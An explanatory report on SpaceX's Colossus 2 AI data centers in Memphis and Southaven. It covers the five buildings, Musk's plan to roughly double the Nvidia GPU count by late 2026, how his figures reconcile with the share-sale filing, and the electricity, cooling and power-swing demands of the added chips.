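# Elon Musk's plan to double the Nvidia chips at the Colossus 2 data center

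## What is Colossus 2, and who owns it?

Colossus 2 is a group of AI data centers on the southern edge of Memphis, Tennessee, and across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, owns it through its AI business, SpaceXAI, which trains the Grok chatbot there and rents computing power to other AI companies. In September 2026 Musk announced that the number of Nvidia chips at the site would roughly double by the end of the year, according to the French technology site Clubic (Rahmoune, 2026, *Le supercalculateur Colossus 2 devrait doubler son nombre de GPU NVIDIA*).

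### Chips, racks and megawatts

A data center is a building full of computers that work for people elsewhere. An ordinary one stores files and serves web pages, while an AI data center mostly multiplies very large tables of numbers. A model such as Grok consists of an enormous set of numbers, called parameters, and producing each word of an answer requires a new round of multiplications with them. Most of those multiplications do not depend on one another, so a chip that can do thousands at once finishes far sooner than one that does them in order. The graphics processing unit, or GPU, is such a chip. It became popular through video games, and demand from AI has made it scarce. Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* describes the Memphis buildings as warehouse-scale halls of servers with GPUs at their core.

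The chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training builds the model. The chips run it over a huge body of text, measure the errors in its predictions, adjust its parameters slightly, and repeat this for weeks or months. A large training run is a single job spread over tens of thousands of chips, which have to combine their corrections before they can take the next step, so one slow connection can hold up the rest. Inference is running the finished model to answer users. One request needs only a few chips, and requests from different people are independent, so a company can easily spread inference over several buildings. The same GPU can do either job, but training depends more on the network between the chips.

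That network starts inside the rack, a steel cabinet that holds a stack of servers. In the first racks at Colossus 1, the older Memphis data center, each server held eight GPUs and each rack held eight servers, so the first 100,000 GPUs needed more than 1,500 racks. Ethernet cables and switches connected the racks, and liquid cooled most of the servers. Nvidia's newer design puts 72 GPUs in one rack and connects them so closely that software can treat them almost as one large processor. SpaceXAI plans to put 220,000 GPUs in one of its buildings, which would take a little over 3,000 racks of the newer design.

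Coverage of the site refers to three Nvidia chips, the H100, GB200 and GB300. The H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022, initially filled Colossus 1. The GB200 and GB300 belong to the next generation, Blackwell. The G stands for Grace, an ordinary central processor that Nvidia mounts on the same module as the GPUs. The GB300 is newer than the GB200 and has about 50% more memory per GPU and faster arithmetic at the lowest precision, both of which help most with inference.

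SpaceX described the first chips at Colossus 2 as "110,000 GB200 processors", which could mean 110,000 GPUs or twice that, because one GB200 module holds two GPUs. *Colossus 2*, a running estimate by the research group Epoch AI based on satellite images and company disclosures, converts them into 278,000 "H100-equivalents", or about 2.5 H100s per processor. That ratio fits one GPU per processor, not two, because Epoch AI's figures work out to roughly two quadrillion simple (8-bit) operations a second for an H100 and five quadrillion for a Blackwell chip. Epoch AI gives the GB300 the same value as the GB200 because this measure doesn't capture the newer chip's advantages. H100-equivalents are therefore a fair guide to raw arithmetic but probably understate the GB300's performance at inference.

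The industry also measures data centers by the electricity they draw. A watt is a rate of use, like liters per minute from a tap. A megawatt is a million watts, and a gigawatt is a billion. Two gigawatts would supply about 1.5 million American homes, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), or about 750 homes per megawatt. Much of the electricity for Colossus 2 comes from gas turbines that SpaceXAI runs in Southaven.

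### From a vacant factory to a part of SpaceX

Musk founded xAI in 2023. He had helped start OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2015, but then fell out with its chief executive, Sam Altman. xAI's chatbot, Grok, was meant to compete with ChatGPT. The company needed a large number of chips in one place and did not want to wait for a new building, which Musk has said could take up to two years, so it looked for an empty factory. According to Scientific American, xAI reportedly considered eight locations around the country before it chose a former Electrolux appliance plant in South Memphis, in an industrial park that already had heavy power lines.

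xAI switched on Colossus there over the Labor Day weekend of 2024 with 100,000 H100 chips, more than any other single AI cluster at the time, as Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk’s just fired up Colossus*, reported. Musk wrote that the job took 122 days from start to finish. Counting back, the start falls around the beginning of May, whereas Hetzner has xAI choosing the site only in June, so it is not clear what Musk took as day one. Even on the most grudging count the pace was extraordinary. Musk promised at once to double the cluster to 200,000 chips within a few months, and by 2026 the building held more than 220,000.

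The second site followed within months. Epoch AI dates the first land clearing, next to an existing warehouse on Tulane Road in the Whitehaven neighborhood of south Memphis, to February 28, 2025. ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026), a Russian report citing the trade publication Datacenter Dynamics, dates the purchase to March. GreenMoney's critical article *Musk mugs Memphis again with xAI Colossus 2 data center* describes a 12-mile drive from there to Colossus 1 through the historic Black neighborhood of Boxtown.

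Sources disagree about when Colossus 2 began operating. Epoch AI dates the first 110,000 GB200 chips to October 2025, when the batteries looked complete and the turbines looked connected. ServerNews reports that the site opened in January 2026, and that Musk spoke then of a full gigawatt while satellite images showed cooling equipment for only about 350 megawatts. October may be when the first chips ran, and January when the opening was publicly announced. The images are better evidence of the site's size in January, since chips cannot run for long without cooling. Epoch AI estimates that a second cluster, of 110,000 GB300 chips, was in place by April 2026, and at least 220,000 more chips by mid-June.

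By then SpaceX had acquired xAI. The *S-1/A*, SpaceX's amended prospectus for its stock market listing, dates the acquisition to February 2026 and groups the data centers, Grok and the social network X as the company's "AI segment". The business goes by SpaceXAI, but the prospectus still uses "xAI" for the acquired subsidiary, and the lawsuits over the turbines began under that name. ServerNews wrote "SpaceXAI/SpaceXSI" in November 2026, but the other accounts from the same week use SpaceXAI alone.

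The change of owner also made more information public. xAI was a private company, and most public figures for its chips came from Musk's posts or from people studying aerial photographs. SpaceX raised $75 billion by selling shares to the public in June 2026, and a company that does this must describe its business in filings for which it is legally responsible. The exact chip counts for the first clusters at Colossus 2 come from such a filing.

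### The five sites

The name Colossus 2 now covers five sites. The chip numbers below are plans that ServerNews reported in November 2026, not counts of the chips in each building at that time.

| Site | Where it stands | What was there before | Planned chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Macrohard | Tulane Road, Memphis | Warehouse | 330,000 |
| Macrohardrr (also spelled Macroharder) | Stateline Road, Southaven | Warehouse | 220,000 |
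| Minihard | Memphis, near the state line | New building | 220,000 |
| Gun Range | Southaven, just south of the state line | Police and fire training center | About 420,000 together with Spam |
| Spam | Southaven | Warehouse for Spam canned meat | See Gun Range |

The first three names are jokes at Microsoft's expense. The Decoder's *xAI snaps up Mississippi warehouse for third massive data center* explains the second. Macrohard is also the name of a software project, separate from the building, which SpaceX describes in the prospectus as a platform to imitate digital office work and eventually create a software company run entirely by AI.

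The Macrohard building is the original warehouse, with about a million square feet of floor and a 40-foot ceiling. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* raised the question of how xAI would fit more than a gigawatt of computing there. It suggested that xAI could add a second story, put a smaller building on another parcel, buy land in Mississippi near the power plant, or pack the existing floor more densely.

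xAI took the Mississippi route within months. On December 30, 2025 Musk wrote on X that the company had bought a third building, which would bring its computing capacity to almost two gigawatts. Bloomberg Government, in *Musk’s xAI Buys Building to Expand ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2025), placed it in Southaven, adjoining Colossus 2. This was Macrohardrr. In January 2026 the state made the purchase official: the Mississippi Governor’s Office, in *Tech leader xAI investing more than $20 billion in Southaven*, announced that xAI was refitting the building and pointed out how close it stood to the company's new power plant site. SuperTalk, a Mississippi radio network, located it on Stateline Road, just south of Tennessee. Its floor is 810,000 square feet, somewhat smaller than Macrohard's.

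Minihard is different because SpaceXAI built it from the ground up. Musk announced it in late July 2026, with the same number of chips as Macrohardrr. In *Elon Is Doing It Again*, Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) say they told their clients in June about a new building at Colossus 2 that later turned out to be Minihard, and they put its construction time at about five months. It is probably the "Building 3" whose roof Epoch AI saw half finished in mid-June. Five months is much shorter than the two years that Musk once gave as the reason for looking for old factories.

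The remaining two sites, Gun Range and Spam, became public in the autumn. Musk confirmed both around the start of November, and The Daily Memphian, in *Musk confirms two additional sites near Macrohard data center*, reported that the company and its subsidiaries were still buying land in Southaven. At Gun Range, which covers about 56 acres, SpaceXAI is putting up two single-story buildings for training. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect that work to take about four months. At Spam, which covers about 53 acres, the company is converting a single-story warehouse and plans to use the chips there for inference. ServerNews says the old Spam building stored the canned meat, while Harress (2026), in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*, calls it a meat plant. A warehouse seems more likely, given ServerNews's description of the conversion, but neither the company nor the Southaven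 officials whom Harress asked would confirm anything about the site.

Harress also writes that the wider Southaven development should have six data centers. The three named sites add up to fewer than six, even if Gun Range counts as two buildings, so either the number includes plans SpaceXAI has not announced or people are counting differently.

Sources differ on what counts as Colossus 2, which affects nearly every figure for it. In its prospectus, SpaceX defines Colossus 2 as its data centers in Memphis and Southaven but doesn't list the buildings, so the definition can expand to include whatever the company adds. Musk's total for the end of 2026 covers all five sites. In September, Scientific American treated Macrohardrr as a third data center, separate from Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and Epoch AI's August estimate covers three buildings. Comparing a chip count from the spring with one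 from November may therefore mean comparing a couple of buildings with a campus that spans two states.

### The owner and the users

SpaceX owns the site, but local property records and permits mostly list other names. CTC Properties, an affiliate of xAI, bought the Tulane Road parcels in 2025 for almost $80 million. MZX Tech, a SpaceX subsidiary, owns the power plant site in Southaven and deals with Mississippi's environmental regulator. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the chips.

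SpaceXAI has moved the training of Grok from Colossus 1 to Colossus 2, where it shares the machines with two other companies on Epoch AI's list. One is Cursor, which makes an AI tool for programmers. The other is Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, direct competitors of Grok. Anthropic rents capacity at both Colossus sites and began using Colossus 2 in June 2026. ServerNews also reports large rental deals with Google and the AI start-up Reflection, but does not link either deal to a particular building.

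## What did Musk announce, and do the numbers add up?

On Thursday, September 24, 2026, Musk wrote on X that Colossus 2 already had 110,000 GB200 and 440,000 GB300 chips. He said another 220,000 GB300s would come online the following week and 220,000 more in November, and that a last 220,000 might follow in late December, with luck. The Chinese financial news service Cailianshe reported the post in *马斯克放下豪言：SpaceX数据中心项目GPU数量到年底将翻一倍！* (2026), published on China National Radio's website, 央广网.

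Some accounts, including Wallstreetcn's *马斯克放话* (2026), date the announcement to September 25. But the Russian technology site iXBT published the chip counts in *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска* (2026) at 7:31 a.m. Moscow time that day, when it was still 11:31 p.m. on September 24 in Memphis.

The sum itself is simple.

| Stage in Musk's post | Chips added | Running total | Compared with September 24 |
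| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Already in place | | 550,000 | 1.0 times |
| The following week | 220,000 | 770,000 | 1.4 times |
| November | 220,000 | 990,000 | 1.8 times |
| Late December, with luck | 220,000 | 1,210,000 | 2.2 times |

The headline claim that the site would more than double depends entirely on the December batch, the one Musk was least sure of. Without it, the total would be just under a million. The Chinese portal Phoenix (凤凰网) left out this condition in *上线66万英伟达Blackwell GPU！马斯克要把Colossus 2建成全球最大AI数据中心* (2026), reporting the batch simply as expected. It also put 660,000 in the headline, which a reader could easily mistake for the new total rather than the number being added.

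The schedule is ambitious even by SpaceX's own standards. The company says in its prospectus that it brought the first cluster at Colossus 2, with 110,000 chips, online in 91 days. Musk proposed to switch on six times as many in the 98 days left in the year. The site grew by about 40,000 chips a month from October 2025, when the first cluster probably started, to September 2026, and the new plan requires roughly 200,000 a month. The comparison is a little unfair to Musk, because chips are counted only when they are turned on, and a building that opens in September has been under construction since the spring or summer.

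央广网 and Wallstreetcn report that xAI had earlier planned to have a million GPUs in Memphis in 2026. Musk put Colossus 1 at 230,000 chips: 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s (a version of the H100 with more memory) and 30,000 GB200s. With the 550,000 at Colossus 2, the two sites had 780,000 in September. The first batch alone would bring the total to exactly one million, and all three would bring it to 1.44 million.

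### First reactions

The most widely repeated reaction came from Sawyer Merritt, a Tesla investor with a large following on X. According to iXBT, Merritt valued the first batch at more than $15 billion and the other two at about $15 billion each, and said the first would go into Minihard, where the racks stand much closer together than in the two older buildings. He thought people did not grasp how incredible the project was, with over $100 billion spent on GPUs and more than two gigawatts of computing, all switched on in record time.

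Those last two figures are for the end of the year, though Merritt wrote as if the work were done. At $15 billion for 220,000 chips, each chip costs about $68,000. At that price, the 780,000 chips at the two sites in September would cost $53 billion, and it takes the full 1.44 million to reach about $98 billion. The electricity figure is also for the end of the year. Fortune's *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors* (2026) reported that SpaceX had told investors in August that it had 1.4 gigawatts of computing and expected to pass two by the end of the year.

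SpaceX investors were calmer. The shares rose 0.8% in early trading on Friday, according to 央广网, at the end of a week in which they had lost 4.4%.

The harder question for analysts was power, and it had been building since August, when Musk set a much larger goal for the whole company. He said on an earnings call that SpaceX's computing capacity at the end of 2027 should be closer to ten gigawatts than to five. Knuhtsen and colleagues argued that this was feasible, and say they got a lot of pushback from people who called it impossible. They stood by their view in November, but wrote that SpaceX builds so fast that it often identifies the power supply "mid-flight". Even these optimistic analysts found a gap: by their count, the company had more than nine gigawatts of data centers on the way and a little over eight gigawatts of power under Musk's management.

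### Why the chips come in steps of 110,000

Every figure Musk gave for Colossus 2 in September is a multiple of 110,000, which looks suspiciously neat. According to a second iXBT article, Musk explained that a cluster's size depends on how many fiber-optic cables can physically plug into its central switch.

A switch passes data between cables and has a fixed number of sockets. The racks in a cluster connect to nearby switches, which connect to larger ones, up to a top layer that joins all the branches. Once the top layer's sockets are full, the builder can add another layer of switches, which costs money and slows traffic, or start a second network next to the first. SpaceXAI seems to limit a single network to 110,000 GPUs, or about 1,530 racks of 72.

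On this account, Colossus 2 is made up of equal blocks, with five in September 2026 and eleven if all three batches arrive. This makes the round numbers more believable, because a builder who fills one network before starting the next would naturally add chips in multiples of 110,000, while someone inflating the count would be unlikely to land on such a multiple every time. But it also means that Musk's figures probably describe the design size of each block, so a few thousand chips could be missing or broken in any of them without changing the number he posted.

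### The starting figure and the share-sale filing

Before September, the best source for the number of chips was the S-1, the prospectus for SpaceX's share sale. In entries quoted by Epoch AI, SpaceX listed a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200 processors, a second of 110,000 GB300s, and a "next phase of expansion" with at least 220,000 more GB300s. That makes at least 440,000, which is 110,000 fewer than Musk's starting figure.

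The two counts agree on the GB200s, so the whole difference lies in the newer chip: at least 330,000 GB300s in the filing, and 440,000 in the post. (The number 440,000 appears in both, once as a total and once as the GB300s alone, and it is easy to mix them up.)

The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs* adds up the chips in the filing and gets about 540,000. This total is also close to Musk's 550,000 only by coincidence, because it includes roughly 100,000 H100s that are in Colossus 1.

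The most natural explanation for the missing 110,000 GPUs is that another block was installed over the summer, since SpaceX wrote "at least" in its filing and more than three months passed between the filing and Musk's post. Some caution is needed, though, because 550,000 was the plan for Colossus 2 long before it was a count. TweakTown's *Elon Musk* gave the same number when the first chips at the site were still weeks away, and so did Red Hot Cyber's *Elon Musk unveils Colossus II, the one-gigawatt AI supercomputer* (2025). Wccftech's *SpaceX rented out Colossus 1 over its mish mash of GPUs* later said that the site "currently" had over 550,000 GPUs, but it may have been presenting the old target as a current count. It appeared before Musk's post and soon after the rental deals of early summer, when the filing supported only 440,000.

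Outside observers had not seen the extra block either. Epoch AI's August 12 estimate was still the equivalent of 440,000 chips, but its newest satellite image was from June 23 and could not show anything built over the summer. The 550,000 figure is therefore plausible, but it rests on Musk's word.

If Musk had the starting figure wrong and the site had 440,000 chips, the three batches would bring it to 1.1 million, or 2.5 times the starting number. A lower starting figure would make the percentage growth larger and the final total slightly smaller.

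### The list of October 31

In a post on October 31, five weeks later, Musk gave a second set of numbers, broken down by building. He listed 220,000 chips each for Macrohardrr, Minihard and Gun Range, about 200,000 for Spam, and about 1.2 million in total. Those four buildings add up to about 860,000, which leaves about 340,000 for Macrohard, the original warehouse on Tulane Road.

ServerNews gives Macrohard 330,000 chips, which is close enough given the rounding and fits exactly three blocks. If Spam also fills whole blocks, it has two, or 220,000 chips, which Musk could have rounded down to "about 200,000". The five buildings would then hold 1.21 million chips, the same total as in September. But Spam may be a little smaller. SpaceXAI plans to use it for inference, which doesn't need one large network, so the company doesn't have to fill whole blocks there.

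The filing may not allow for 330,000 chips in Macrohard. The first two clusters, with 220,000 chips in total, almost certainly went there. Epoch AI believes both were running by April 2026, when satellite images showed workers only beginning to install the large cooling equipment at the second building. If the next phase, of at least 220,000 chips, then filled Macrohardrr, Macrohard would still be 110,000 chips short of 330,000.

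Musk's September count exceeds the filing by 110,000 chips, the same 110,000 that Macrohard needs to reach 330,000. Once they are in place, the two warehouses hold 550,000 chips in total, and each of the three batches has its own building.

| Building | Chips on the October 31 list | Likely match in the earlier counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Macrohard | 330,000 to 340,000, by subtraction | First two clusters in the filing, plus one block that the filing does not list |
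| Macrohardrr | 220,000 | "Next phase" in the filing |
| Minihard | 220,000 | First batch |
| Gun Range | 220,000 | Second or third batch |
| Spam | About 200,000 | Second or third batch |

SpaceX has not published such a table, and only the entry for Minihard has a named source, Merritt. The matching is inferred from the sizes, which fit too well for it to be far wrong. The dates fit less well. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that no hall was standing yet at the newest sites in mid-September, and four months of building at Gun Range would last into January. Either the November batch was meant for somewhere else, or the schedule was already slipping when Musk posted it.

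The October list is also far larger than Epoch AI's August projection of 1.8 million H100-equivalents for the first quarter of 2027. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, the list's 1.21 million chips equal roughly 3.1 million. Most of the difference comes from Gun Range and Spam, two buildings that were not yet public and so were not among the three in Epoch AI's forecast.

### One GPU or two?

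All these calculations assume that "a GB300" means one GPU, but Nvidia's GB300 module holds two. If Musk was counting modules, 1.21 million of them would hold 2.42 million GPUs, and every estimate of cost, power and computing would be off by a factor of two.

Musk's figures for Colossus 1 add up to 230,000 GPUs if each of the 30,000 GB200s is one GPU, and to 260,000 if each is a module with two. The lower total seems more likely, because Anthropic described the site as having over 220,000 GPUs when it rented all of it in May 2026, according to Epoch AI. A 2025 TweakTown headline also put the number of "AI GPUs" there at 230,000.

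Google's rental contract also suggests that a block has 110,000 GPUs. Wccftech quotes the contract as covering 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, which matches the figure for one of Musk's blocks, and the wording makes clear that the unit is the GPU. SpaceX could be renting Google half of a larger block, but a 110,000-GPU block is the simpler explanation. Epoch AI's conversion also fits one GPU per processor, and together the two are about as conclusive as evidence could be without a statement from SpaceX.

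### Why twice the chips need not mean twice the computing

Epoch AI rates the GB200 and the GB300 at the same number of operations per second, so 2.2 times the chips would give 2.2 times the computing power. Total memory would be about 2.3 times as large, because the GB300 has about 50% more memory than the GB200 and its share of the site's chips would rise from 80% to 91%. More memory helps with inference, where the chips have to hold a large model and many users' conversations at once.

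Inference comes closest to using all of this, because a second building can serve about as many people as the first if enough people want the service.

Training is harder to speed up. Suppose that one step of a training run takes ten seconds of arithmetic, after which the chips spend two seconds exchanging their corrections. Twice as many chips can do the arithmetic in five seconds, but the exchange still takes at least two. The step therefore goes from twelve seconds to at least seven, and the run goes at most about 1.7 times as fast. Engineers can overlap part of the exchange with the arithmetic, or keep the chips busy by giving them twice as much text per step. But the model doesn't learn twice as much from a step with twice the text, so part of the gain is lost. Twice as many chips also means that something breaks twice as often, and in a single large job one broken chip can stall all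 the others.

The numbers in this example are invented, and the real loss depends on the network that links the chips in blocks of 110,000. A run that spans several blocks has to send its corrections between networks, and sometimes between buildings, while one that fits inside a single block gains nothing directly from the other ten. SpaceX describes itself as the first company with a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster", meaning one whose chips can all work on the same job, but the same filing gives about one gigawatt as the computing power of Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 together. The phrase is better read as describing what SpaceX owns than any training run, because a single job of that size would need every chip at both sites, including those that Anthropic rents.

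More blocks are useful to an AI company even if it never joins them. Researchers can run eleven experiments at once instead of five, or train the next model in one building while serving the current model from another. For a company in a hurry, this may help more than a single faster training run.

Grok may not get all of the added chips. Anthropic's contract covers about 325,000 GPUs across the two sites, and Google's covers another 110,000. Out of 780,000 chips, that leaves 345,000 for SpaceXAI and its smaller customers. Out of 1.44 million, it leaves about a million, nearly three times as many. But SpaceX wrote in the prospectus that it expected to sign more such contracts, which would reduce the number left over.

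## How much electricity would the added chips need?

Running the 660,000 added chips would take roughly 1.5 to 1.7 gigawatts, and running all 1.21 million chips at Colossus 2 would take about 2.7 to 3.2 gigawatts. Both ranges are for peak demand and include cooling and other supporting equipment. SpaceX has published power figures for the chips, so most of the uncertainty comes from the network, the cooling and how heavily the chips are used.

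### From one chip to a rack

SpaceX's prospectus lists about 210 megawatts for the first 110,000 GB200s and 220 megawatts for the next 110,000 GB300s, or 1.9 kilowatts per GB200 and 2.0 per GB300. A microwave oven uses about one kilowatt. For the 220,000 GB300s that were to follow, SpaceX wrote only "over 400" megawatts, which is consistent with the same rate. The first 100,000 H100s at Colossus 1 had 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each. The GB200 and GB300, which are both Blackwell chips, therefore use about 50% more electricity than an H100, but they do about 2.5 times as much arithmetic.

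The GPU accounts for only part of this. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026), a study of one of Meta's data centers, reports that each GPU in a GB200 can draw up to 1.2 kilowatts. The ordinary processors, memory and network cards in the same server also need electricity. Epoch AI estimates from Nvidia's specifications that a server draws 1.53 times as much as its GPUs alone, or 1.84 kilowatts per GPU.

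Nvidia's own rack figures work out to about an eighth less power per GPU than SpaceX's. Nvidia's *Hardware*, part of the manual for the 72-GPU GB200 rack, gives about 120 kilowatts per rack, or 1.67 per GPU. For the newer generation, Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* gives about 56 kilowatts for a conventional rack of four eight-GPU B300 servers, or 1.75 per GPU.

Network equipment may explain the gap between Nvidia's and SpaceX's figures for the GB200. SpaceX defines its measure, "Nameplate Compute Draw", as the number of installed GPUs times their "all-in power draw". It excludes cooling and losses in the power lines but doesn't specify whether it includes the switches that connect the racks. If those switches and other shared equipment add 14%, as Epoch AI assumes, Nvidia's 1.67 kilowatts per GPU becomes 1.90, almost exactly SpaceX's figure. Epoch AI treats SpaceX's figures as server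 power alone and adds 14% to them. This may count the switches twice, but it is the safer assumption for sizing a power plant.

SpaceX's power figures also help estimate how many chips were at the site before the expansion. At the rates in the filing, the 230,000 chips at Colossus 1 need about 320 megawatts and the first two clusters at Colossus 2 need 430, for a total of 750. Yet SpaceX put its total at 1.0 gigawatt on March 31, 2026. Another block of 110,000 GB300s would fill most of the gap. Adding that block and the 220,000 chips of the next phase brings the total to 1.4 gigawatts, the figure SpaceX gave investors in August. The 110,000 chips that appear in Musk's September count but not in the filing's list were therefore probably installed by the spring, earlier than the dates of the two documents suggest. All these numbers come from SpaceX, so the match is evidence of consistent bookkeeping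 but doesn't independently confirm the chip count.

By the same measure, each batch adds 440 megawatts. In August, SpaceX forecast more than two gigawatts by the end of the year. Reaching that level would require only the first two batches.

### From the rack to the whole site

Calculating how much electricity the site needs from the servers' power takes two more steps. The first adds the equipment that the servers share, such as network switches and management computers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets IT power at 1.14 times server power, a ratio based on expert advice and one of Nvidia's reference designs. At that ratio, the first cluster's 210 megawatts of server power become 239 megawatts of IT power.

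The estimates differ more in the second step, which adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses. SemiAnalysis assumes a PUE, the ratio of facility power to IT power, of 1.10 to 1.15. That is close to the 2023 average of 1.14 for specialized AI facilities, which Epoch AI's *Estimation* takes from a report on energy use in American data centers. But for most companies other than giants like Google and Amazon, Epoch AI's default is 1.4, which it got by averaging 1.44 from an industry survey and the 1.35 that SemiAnalysis uses for a typical rented facility.

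Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. PUE is usually an average over time, but Epoch AI's 1.4 is for peak operation, such as on a hot afternoon, when cooling uses the most power. A power plant has to be able to supply enough electricity for that peak.

| Step | 660,000 added chips | All 1.21 million chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Server power at SpaceX's rates | 1.3 GW | 2.4 GW |
| IT power (times 1.14) | 1.5 GW | 2.7 GW |
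| Facility power at a PUE of 1.10 | 1.7 GW | 3.0 GW |
| Facility power at a PUE of 1.15 | 1.7 GW | 3.2 GW |
| Facility power at a PUE of 1.4 | 2.1 GW | 3.8 GW |

If SpaceX's figures already include the network, the middle step is unnecessary, and a PUE of 1.10 gives about 1.5 gigawatts for the added chips and 2.7 for the whole site. Those are the low ends of the ranges at the start of this section. The high ends include the middle step and use a PUE of 1.15. A PUE of 1.4 would put the total well above both ranges, so the estimates depend on how efficient the cooling is.

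Each batch accounts for a third of the added demand, or about half a gigawatt. If the December batch is late, the site will need that much less power until it arrives.

### How the cooling changes the total

Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. An ordinary data center rack uses about 10 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, and a 72-GPU rack produces more than ten times as much heat in a similar space. Fans cannot easily move enough air through a rack that full. In the GB200 rack, liquid flowing through attached metal plates cools the GPUs and central processors, while fans cool the network cards and storage drives.

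Liquid cooling saves electricity inside the rack because the fans do less work. In Meta's design, the fans use about 290 of the rack's more than 50,000 watts. The PUE doesn't show this saving, because a server's fans count as IT power. Replacing them with liquid cooling lowers total electricity use but can make the PUE look slightly worse.

The liquid then releases its heat into the outdoor air. Epoch AI identifies two kinds of equipment for this around Colossus 2 in satellite images. The site started with air-cooled chillers, which work like refrigerators. Their compressors make the liquid colder than it would otherwise get, which uses considerable electricity. SpaceXAI later added large arrays of dry coolers, which resemble a car's radiator and need little more than fans and pumps. The site can be called both liquid-cooled and air-cooled because liquid carries heat away from the chips and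 the outdoor equipment releases that heat into the air.

A data center can also cool its liquid by evaporating water, which generally takes less electricity. Epoch AI estimates that air-cooled and water-cooled chillers differ in efficiency by up to a factor of two. With 1.5 gigawatts of added IT power at Colossus 2, cooling and losses would take 150 megawatts at a PUE of 1.10 and 600 megawatts at a PUE of 1.4, a difference large enough to run the servers of an entire batch.

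The dry coolers make a low PUE plausible for much of the year. But they cannot cool the liquid below the outside air temperature, so on a July afternoon in Memphis the chillers probably have to do more of the cooling. Meta's records show the same pattern, with cooling power briefly exceeding the planners' allowance in summer. Chips that arrive between October and December will not go through a summer until 2027, so cooling them will be easier in the first winter than over a full year.

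### Why the chips may draw less than their rating

SpaceX's measure counts what the company has installed, and SpaceX cautions in the prospectus that it "does not represent actual power consumption or utilization". Some chips are always broken, idle or waiting for data.

Even a busy rack rarely draws its maximum power, because its parts don't all peak at once. Ardestani and colleagues added up the maximum for every component in a Meta rack of 36 GB200s and got 72 kilowatts, or 2.0 per GPU. Meta budgeted 49 kilowatts, or about 1.4 per GPU. SpaceX's rate is very close to 2.0, which suggests that it is also near the sum of the maximums. The comparison is imperfect because Meta's racks have more central processors and network cards per GPU than Nvidia's standard design.

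Meta also limits the power its GPUs draw. It planned for 960 watts each instead of the full 1,200, and raised the limit to 1,020 after measuring what the racks actually used. In Meta's planning simulations, going from 1,200 watts to 1,000 cut power by 17% but performance by only 5%. The loss falls mainly on arithmetic, because the GPU's memory and the exchange of data between chips run at the same speed at both settings. A company with a fixed supply of electricity can use the power it saves to run more chips, and Meta's planners expected about 9% more total computing from a 1,000-watt limit. Nvidia now markets a package of hardware and software for this purpose and promises up to 40% more GPUs within the same site power.

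SpaceXAI has a strong reason to limit the chips' power if it has more chips than electricity. Limiting each of the 1.21 million chips to 180 watts below its maximum would free about 220 megawatts, which is what the servers in a 110,000-chip block use. This assumes that the GB300 responds to the limit as the GB200 does.

Meta's site has 83,000 GB200s and a power budget of 150 megawatts, or 1.8 kilowatts per GPU including networking and storage. At that rate, the 660,000 added chips would need 1.2 gigawatts of IT power, a fifth less than the figure in the table. With efficient cooling, the facility would need 1.3 to 1.4 gigawatts, a reasonable minimum for chips training at full load. During inference, power use could fall further when fewer people are using the service.

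### Why training makes the load swing

A training run alternates between arithmetic, when every chip works near its limit, and the exchange of corrections, when most of each chip sits idle. All the chips switch at nearly the same time, so the whole cluster's power demand rises and falls with them. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), by a team that included engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports this pattern on racks of H100s during a large run. Most of the fluctuation repeated at rates from once every five seconds to three times a second.

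The swings in power draw are large. In *EasyRider*, Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) estimate that a job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 while communicating. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) estimates a swing of about 67 megawatts for 100,000 H100s. Neither figure is for Blackwell GPUs, which draw at least 1.7 times as much power. If the estimates are scaled up for chip count and power, a single run on one of SpaceXAI's 110,000-chip blocks would swing by roughly 105 to 125 megawatts, about half of the block's total draw.

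Power use at the eleven planned blocks might not rise and fall together. Separate training runs aren't synchronized, so one block's dip often coincides with another's peak, and chips that serve users start and stop independently. The swings would be hardest on the power supply if one job ran across several blocks, and SpaceX advertises the ability to run a single task on a gigawatt of chips.

A generator cannot follow changes this fast. Electricity supply has to match demand at every moment. When demand suddenly drops, the turbines briefly receive more power than the load takes from them, so they speed up and the frequency of the current rises. In the United States, the frequency is supposed to stay within about 0.1 cycles per second of 60. Jensen and colleagues write that a fast gas turbine can change its output by 10 to 20 megawatts a minute. Even forty such turbines would need around ten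 to twenty seconds to follow a swing of 125 megawatts, and by then the chips' demand would have changed direction several times.

Repetition makes the problem worse because small pushes at the right rhythm can build up a large motion, as on a playground swing. Power systems have several natural rhythms. Choukse and colleagues list slow ones, below one cycle a second, between distant parts of a grid. Generators in the same plant can rock against one another at 1 to 2.5 cycles a second, and the heavy parts along a turbine's shaft can twist against one another at about 7 or more. The power swings they recorded overlap the first two ranges. They are too slow to match the shafts directly, but a load that switches on and off abruptly also contains weaker, faster ripples, which over time could fatigue or even break a shaft. Siemens Energy's *Impact of the AI datacenter on the nearby generation plant*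 (2025) also warns of twisting shafts and early wear, though Siemens Energy sells equipment to prevent them.

The rocking between neighboring generators is probably the most relevant to Colossus 2, since SpaceXAI runs many of them side by side. A private plant is also much smaller than a regional grid, so 125 megawatts is a much larger share of its total.

In January 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida set off an oscillation of about 200 megawatts that spread across the grid and stopped only when operators shut the unit down. Choukse and colleagues write that it caused no serious disruption, but Jensen and colleagues say it damaged generators hundreds of miles away. One large training run could produce a power swing more than half as large.

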